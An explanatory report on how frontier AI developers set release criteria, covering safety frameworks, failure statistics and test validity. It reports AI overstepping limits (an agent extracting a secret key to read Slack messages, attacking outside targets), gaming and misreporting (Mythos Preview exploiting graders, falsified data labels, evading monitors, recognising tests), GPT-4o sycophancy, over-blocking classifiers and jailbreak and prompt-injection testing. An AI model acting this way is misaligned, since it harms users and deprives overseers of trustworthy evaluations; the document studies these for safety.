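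| xAI, August 2025 | Share of dangerous requests answered; honesty under pressure | Below 1 in 20; below 1 in 2 | The model fails the criterion for deployment | Staff responsible for each risk |

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic would hold back a model can depend partly on what their rivals have done. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, remains more protective than that developer, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

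### Where the companies give numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic give their most precise figures for the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI capabilities advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

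Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling research output would not necessarily be enough, because it does not always double progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 after readers found that the original wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean doubling either output or progress.

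OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement at a higher speed. AI would have to produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for instance four weeks, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, meaning it appears only after the change has happened. Its leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", for which it gives no numerical threshold.

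These figures are hard to use as launch criteria because they describe the pace of a whole research programme, not the behaviour of the model awaiting release. By the time OpenAI had measured several months of fivefold progress, its staff would have been using the models responsible for that whole period. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. This would let it act sooner, but forecasting requires the sort of judgement that a numerical threshold is supposed to replace.

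METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses benchmark scores in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, its template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. A developer begins with preliminary tests that take little effort and compares the results with a threshold for general capability and further "pre-hazard" thresholds. Additional measures, with thresholds for hazardous capabilities, apply to more advanced models. METR presents many of the details as placeholders for each company to replace. A benchmark cut-off suits the preliminary stage because it only has to identify models that need a closer look, so a false alarm leads to some extra testing but does not block a release.

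### An assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company combining the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. Even the highest-scoring company could therefore have improved considerably by copying its competitors, but it would still have missed nearly half of the possible marks.

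The companies were weakest in nearly the same areas. They generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The first gap matters most for release criteria, because a company that has never stated how much risk it accepts can call almost any safeguard sufficient.

The study graded documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework, or score badly because it was careful but published little. The criteria also favour the methods of older industries, which can estimate risk from much longer accident records. Several frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes an overall risk assessment, but makes fewer unconditional commitments.

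### Safety cases for training

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. The following month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it set out initial guidelines that apply before a model is finished. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

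According to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI requires the training team to document how it trains the model to behave as intended, confines it to closed computing environments, and monitors its actions. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. The person in charge of the run is answerable for the safety case, and OpenAI will take this into account in performance reviews.

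The veto is a considerable change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision. The dissent report also makes it someone's explicit task to argue against the run, which would have helped the engineers at Thiokol.

Under one of OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This works almost exactly like an error budget policy, because the condition, time limit and consequence are all fixed beforehand and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate that case. According to Bu, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required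 a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before its release.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, objects to a proposal that companies be required to stop development whenever outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In Westover's view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and they would approve dangerous models. Reviews of deployment would also not prevent the theft of models or research before release.

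If reviewers reject every argument that leaves serious doubt, the lack of a good method will delay models. Westover expects commercial pressure to push reviewers to approve such arguments instead, but also acknowledges that safety cases might delay AI for too long. As a stopgap, Westover suggests simpler legal limits, such as forbidding companies to use a model for AI research until it is six months old. Auditors could enforce a waiting period without agreeing on how dangerous the model was, but it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

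Anthropic also expects the arguments to become harder to make. When a model first becomes capable enough to raise concerns about sabotage, its developer may be able to argue simply that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. For stronger models, the developer will need evidence that the developer would notice and stop sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. Eventually AI systems may do much of the research behind the safety case, and the developer will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

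OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. Evidence that supported one model's safety case may therefore not hold for the next model.

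## Which failure measures carry over from reliability engineering?

Most frontier model failures that affect users are far less serious than the harms in the safety frameworks. For example, the service goes offline, an answer takes too long, or a safety classifier blocks a student's chemistry homework. Developers could set release criteria for such failures much as web companies do, using error budgets. Error budgets work less well as failures become rarer, harder to recognise and harder to undo, and they do not work at all for the worst failures.

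| Failure | Does the measure carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | Yes | Servers record them automatically |
| Slow responses | Yes | Servers time every request, and a canary shows whether the new version is slower |
| Failed tool calls | Yes | The tool returns an error |
| Regressions on fixed tasks | Yes | The old and new versions can take the same test |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Yes | They are frequent, and the harm is small and reversible |
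| Jailbreaks from a fixed set of attacks | With changes | Real attackers adapt, so the rate describes the test and not actual use |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | With changes | They range from trivial to serious, and a monitor has to recognise them |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | No | One success may be too many, and the harm appears later and elsewhere |
| Large-scale sabotage | No | One success may be too many, and a capable model may hide it |

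### Failures that developers can already count

An outage at an AI company is like an outage anywhere else, so the developer can count failed requests against a service-level objective (SLO) and return users to the older model. Latency carries over for similar reasons. Google points out that a service that answers every request may still have a problem, because it could be taking ten times as long as usual.

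It can be hard to tell whether a new AI model caused a slowdown. A rush of users can slow the servers even if the model has no fault, and Anthropic expected demand for Claude Fable 5 to be "very high, and difficult to predict" when it launched the model in June 2026. A model may also take longer because it writes longer answers. Here too, developers need a control group in which the old model handles similar requests.

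Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can also fail when they use other software. A tool call is a model's request to a program such as a search engine or a customer database. If the model gets the format wrong, the program returns an error, so nobody has to judge whether the call failed. The digital bank Nubank looks for such errors by running its customer-service agents in simulations before customers use them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes, and the checks have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But the simulations cannot test response times or side effects, because the bank replaces any tool that stores or changes information with an imitation, so Nubank also uses live trials.

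A regression is a loss of something the old version could do. Developers can look for regressions by giving both versions the same tasks, but they have to tell a real decline from chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to do this for language models. Some developers had already published confidence intervals, but Miller found that those for Meta's Llama 3 were probably too narrow on some tests and too wide on others.

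Miller treats the questions as a random sample of all the questions the developer might have asked. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 90% on 400 questions, this is about 3 percentage points each way, so a fall to 88% could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so this reduces the variance of the estimated difference between their scores, by a third in one of Miller's examples.

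Fixed tasks remain useful even when models have almost mastered them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates across a million variations of a school maths problem. Two models that would both have scored above 99.9% failed at rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, so one failed more than twice as often as the other.

Release criteria can also limit how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safety classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. These events suit an SLO because they are frequent, the servers log them, and the user still gets a reply. Anthropic could promise, for example, that at least 95% of sessions will not trigger a classifier.

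Some of the requests counted in the 5% were presumably dangerous, so the figure is not an error rate. To find the error rate, reviewers would have to read a sample of the blocked requests and decide which were harmless. The 5% is also an average, and the rate differs between users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist would have run into the safeguards in far more than one session in 20.

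A developer could meet any limit on false alarms by weakening its classifiers, so it needs a limit on missed attacks too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra improved on its predecessors in both respects.

### Jailbreaks and unauthorised actions

Developers can count successful jailbreaks by trying the same attacks on each new model. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models and reported the share it refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra was less likely to pass just because it had learned the attacks in training. But the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. This would make it easier to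 meet a criterion that requires a new model to resist more of these attacks than the last one.

The criterion also has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect an agent. It used 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

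Repeating a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

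Anthropic instead describes how much effort attackers have spent. An outside bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test, so the result depends on who does the attacking. A release criterion could use any of these measures if it fixes the attacks, the number of attempts or hours, and the skill of the attackers. The developer should then use the result to compare versions, not to predict how many real attackers will succeed. It also needs to add new attacks regularly, or the test will soon cover only methods that attackers have abandoned. It should report the results for these new attacks separately.

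Failure measures need different changes to cover unauthorised actions by agents. To estimate how often Astra would take such actions, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. An AI monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

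Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or about 627 per million tasks, and Sol received 73, or about 1,346 per million. Given the small count, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 430 to 880 per million. As an illustration, if agents performed 10 million tasks a day and a canary release handled 1% of them, it would handle 100,000 tasks a day. At the measured rates, Sol would receive about 135 of these flags in a day and Astra about 63, so one day would be enough to tell them apart. A developer could reasonably include a limit on such flags in its release criteria.

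An error budget would need separate limits for each level of severity. The monitor gave level 1 or 2 flags to 13.62% of Astra's tasks, more than 200 times the share that received a serious flag. If all flags counted equally, an agent that overstated its success slightly less often could delete many more files and still stay within budget. The developer should also track each type of action, because flags for credential searches became more common with Astra even as the total fell.

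A monitor's flag is a judgement, unlike an error code, so people would have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged tasks to see how often the monitor is wrong. What counts as unauthorised also depends on the instructions. In simulated hacking challenges run by UK AISI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade it more explicitly.

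### Weapons and large-scale sabotage

When a model answers a request for help with a weapon, it produces no error code. The reply may look like ordinary technical advice, and the user may have split the question into parts that seem harmless separately. If an attack follows, it may come months later, when investigators would struggle to connect it to a particular version of the model. Comparing users with a control group would not solve this, because attacks would be too rare to compare between groups.

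Sabotage is also hard to count because successful sabotage may look like normal work. A low count could mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its actions well, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Testers can count smaller acts of deception, such as falsifying data labels. In a simulated research task, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra did this in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. These figures help compare the two models, but nobody knows how to convert such rates into a probability of large-scale sabotage.

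Developers can still apply SLOs to the safeguards against these harms. They could require that classifiers run on a set share of requests, or that staff respond to serious alerts within a set time. Developers should not release a model that misses such a target, but the target can be only part of the case for release, because a model that meets it could still help someone build a weapon.

### How much a clean test can rule out

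Failures that do not appear in a test may still be common enough to matter. Suppose that each task is independent and has the same probability *p* of failing. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

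*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Doctors use the rule for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains, because a small trial with no complications does not show that the risk is zero. The approximation is very close to the exact requirements, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives as 29 clean trials to show that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

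The required number of tests soon becomes impractical as the target failure rate falls. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion, the rate aviation regulators apply to each flight hour, would take about three billion runs without a failure.

In OpenAI's simulation, neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With the number of tasks rounded to 54,000, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. At the illustrative 10 million tasks a day, there could be up to about 556 of them a day. The real number may be far lower or even zero, but this test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

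A canary can take weeks to reveal a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks and the canary handles 100,000 tasks a day, the chance of seeing it on the first day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Reaching a 95% chance would take 3 million tasks, or 30 days. After a full release, the same failure would happen about ten times a day.

At least one failure has to happen before anyone can see the problem, however small the canary is. On average, this takes ten days with the canary and about two and a half hours at full traffic. The canary reduces the number of further failures that happen while engineers respond. If they take a day, they can expect 0.1 further failures with the canary and ten with a full release. This helps a great deal when an agent is deleting people's files, but much less when the risk involves a weapon, because the aim then is to prevent the first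 failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean test provides. If a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. The same benchmark is large enough to give strong evidence about harms that would occur once in 100 prompts. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

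Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer tests. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. But if the attackers would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, their failure is not evidence either way. A developer that relies on such evidence has to show that its attackers would have succeeded against an unsafe model.

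### Why the failures are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that the test tasks resemble those the model will be given in use. This roughly holds for a mobile game, because a player whose request fails has no reason to make it fail again. It holds less well for harmful requests, because people who want a harmful answer look for the wording most likely to produce one.

Wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without designing any version as an attack. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but to a rephrased version of it nearly one time in five. Someone who tried that version ten times would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

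An attacker can then publish the wording, and thousands of people can use it against the same model. One-in-a-million failures could become common within days without any change to the model. The 54,000 earlier tests would not have predicted this because they all came before anyone knew the jailbreak. A criterion based on the average rate of past failures therefore needs another rule for jailbreaks that work repeatedly, such as halting the rollout as soon as staff confirm one.

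Test tasks can also be related to one another. Miller examined DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, and allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error. The test therefore provides about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. If OpenAI's 54,000 tasks were as closely related as those in DROP, they would provide as much information as roughly 5,800 independent tasks, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 1,900.

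Agents make the problem worse because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes tasks linked through memory or tool use from its reliability model because they violate the independence assumption. Developers can reduce the error by counting whole projects or users instead of individual steps, though this leaves them with fewer tests.

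### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers may be able to learn about rare failures before any occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's behavior in a large deployment from tests on far fewer queries. Because a model can answer the same query in different ways, they estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. Two queries may both look safe when tried once, even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

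Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert each one, *p*, into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, at the top of the range, these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected after launch.

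Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. It would be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, and the latter is a probability of roughly 1 in 60. The developer could predict that someone will find a fairly effective query even though every answer in its test was harmless.

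The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. The method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. In this test, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In another comparison, 86% of the forecasts were that close when the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. But the average error in the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

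For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it took little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated whole answers and looked for key words. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, fairly accurately, but only on multiple-choice questions.

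Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or shifts in the kinds of queries people send. They also did not forecast for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, because checking those forecasts would have been too expensive. A high forecast can therefore serve as a warning that a failure is likely, but a low forecast does not rule it out.

Later researchers have tried to measure small probabilities more efficiently. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the change mathematically. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and it can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also doesn't require choosing one harmful sentence in advance. It does require access to the model's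 weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually does not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another method and suggests using the results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method divides a rare event into steps, each more severe than the last. If a tenth of prompts reach the first step, a tenth of those reach the second, and a tenth of those reach the third, the final probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long outputs from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the team created the prompts artificially and warns that the results do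 not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead had new models continue real conversations that users had held with older ones. This method works best for fairly common misbehaviour. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 9.5%, the same as for the canary on its first day, because the expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases.

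### Should a developer budget for severe harm?

Software teams can budget for a certain number of failed requests, but few people would let a company budget for deaths in the same way. *R-BED* holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected value as the certain death of one person, but only the first could destroy a city.

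Consent is another reason to reject such a budget. When a web company sets an SLO, the managers and engineers who accept the target also have to deal with the failures, and dissatisfied users can leave. The people who would die in a biological attack may never have used the model and receive none of the revenue from its release. A written allowance could also encourage a company to take more risk. Like NASA's managers with O-ring damage, the company might treat each year without a catastrophe as proof that it could do so safely.

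One reason to state a number is that no useful model has zero risk, and no test can show that one does. If a company says it will tolerate no risk but releases a model anyway, it has accepted some risk without saying how much. Aviation regulators accept some risk openly when they set their limit. Withholding a model can also cause harm. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to organisations that defend important software. Without it, they might have found fewer flaws before criminals did.

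Both sides can be partly right if a risk threshold is not treated as an error budget. An error budget lets a team use up its remaining allowed failures, whereas a company well below a risk threshold is not entitled to take more risk elsewhere. The threshold also has to cover all releases together. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 independent releases would have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one. No company can control that total alone, which is a reason for regulators to set the threshold, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose.

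After a severe failure, the developer should halt the rollout and cut off access where it can, as Google would after a leak of private contacts. It should do this even if the estimated probability of such a failure is still below a very low ceiling, because one confirmed case would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

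## How well do tests before launch predict behaviour after it?

A release criterion can block a bad model only if its tests predict how the model will behave after launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model update that had done well in tests, then had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

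OpenAI tested each update with offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, to measure personality and skills such as maths and coding. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered misuse by malicious users. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress. Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether anything felt wrong. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, similar to a canary rollout, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

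The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague objection and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

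An A/B test was a poor way to find this fault, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then used the same kind of rating in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well because of its fault. Canary rollouts of ordinary software rarely have this problem, because the software isn't trained on the metrics used to check it.

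OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days, and the rollback could not undo anything they had done on its advice.

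The company then said that hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality could now block a launch, and that it would act on qualitative signals even when the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

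Under the new rules, the expert testers' unease could have stopped the update. However, OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough, so managers who want to launch can still dismiss an objection as too vague. OpenAI could agree beforehand that if, say, three testers independently report something odd, even without proof that the model is faulty, the launch will be delayed until someone has designed a test for it.

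### Saturated tests

A test saturates when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. This is a particular problem for capability thresholds. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer can give it easier tasks that any model with that ability could do. If the model fails them, the developer can rule out the ability, but if it passes, the developer needs a harder test to tell whether the model has the ability.

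Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company opened only to selected partners, reports that the model saturated many of the most concrete and objectively scored evaluations. Anthropic gave it 35 hacking challenges from the public benchmark Cybench, ten times each, and it solved every one every time. In a programming task, it made a piece of code run 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of human work. The company now reports results from its automated research tasks only to compare new models with old ones.

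That left Anthropic with trends and staff opinion to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. To measure the trend, it combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. Improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the two periods. A doubling counts towards the threshold only if the automation of research caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had given them little help. It conceded that it could not publicly support this conclusion with evidence, because the details were sensitive.

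Anthropic also points out that the trend could not measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up development of the next model, because any AI contribution to Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would increase overall progress less than twofold, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power.

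Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. It based its decision mainly on daily experience, which suggested that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

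The conclusion may well have been right. Anthropic published several of the model's mistakes, including a session in which it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a favourable result by chance. But a survey and a general impression make a weak release criterion, because a company can decide how seriously to take them after seeing the results.

When its earlier safety tests became too easy, OpenAI built harder ones around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The new tests can distinguish between recent models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The tests can therefore show that a new model is safer than the last one, but not how often it will fail after launch.

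### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if the model may have seen the questions or answers during training, and a high score could then reflect memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded. OpenAI rated it Critical on the combined evidence.

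In this case, contamination would have led OpenAI to overestimate the danger and add unneeded safeguards. The error is more serious in a test of good behaviour, where a falsely high score could let an unsafe model pass. New questions solve the problem only for a while, because developers may train the next model on data that includes them. They are also expensive to write, and a set of 20 gives an imprecise score.

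A model can also find the answers while taking the test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use to score it and trained its forecasting program on them. In a task that measured speed, it moved most of the computation outside the timed section of the program. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs, and people checked all the highest scores by hand.

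Some errors have simpler causes, such as mistakes in grading or setup. Anthropic found that its grading of Cybench had marked some correct solutions as wrong, and OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test. A developer that sets a pass mark should have someone else repeat the test, especially if the result is close to that mark.

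### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers measure this in several ways, which give very different results:

| Model | Sign of recognition | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Its reasoning mentions a test of whether it behaves as intended | 1.2–26.8% of tests for misbehaviour | 0.018% |
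| Claude Mythos Preview | Its text or internal activity suggests that it suspects a test | 7.6% of turns | 0.3% of turns |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning mentions a test | 9.6% of replayed coding tasks | 0.76%, for a mix of models |

Williams and colleagues obtained the figures for GPT-5.2 in a study of traffic from August 2025 to March 2026. The first row shows how easily a model can recognise a test when asked whether it is in one. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The second row shows that the question came up much less often in the model's own reasoning.

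A model may not write down its suspicion that it is being tested, so Anthropic used a tool that translates patterns of internal activity into words. By this measure, Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the company's main set of behaviour tests, usually without writing anything about it. In one test, the model had to work advertisements into cooking advice without telling the user that companies had paid for them. It wrote nothing about being tested, but the tool translated its internal activity as "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity". Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so it could not tell whether such unwritten suspicion was increasing.

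A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for release criteria only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic examined this in an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and repeating its behaviour tests. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping users with harmful aims. Deception increased only slightly, and the model still behaved better than its predecessors did without the suppression. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, again with "only modest behavioral effects".

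In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra's advantage therefore did not come from the tasks in which it openly recognised a test, though the comparison could not detect suspicions that Astra did not write down.

Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. The model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

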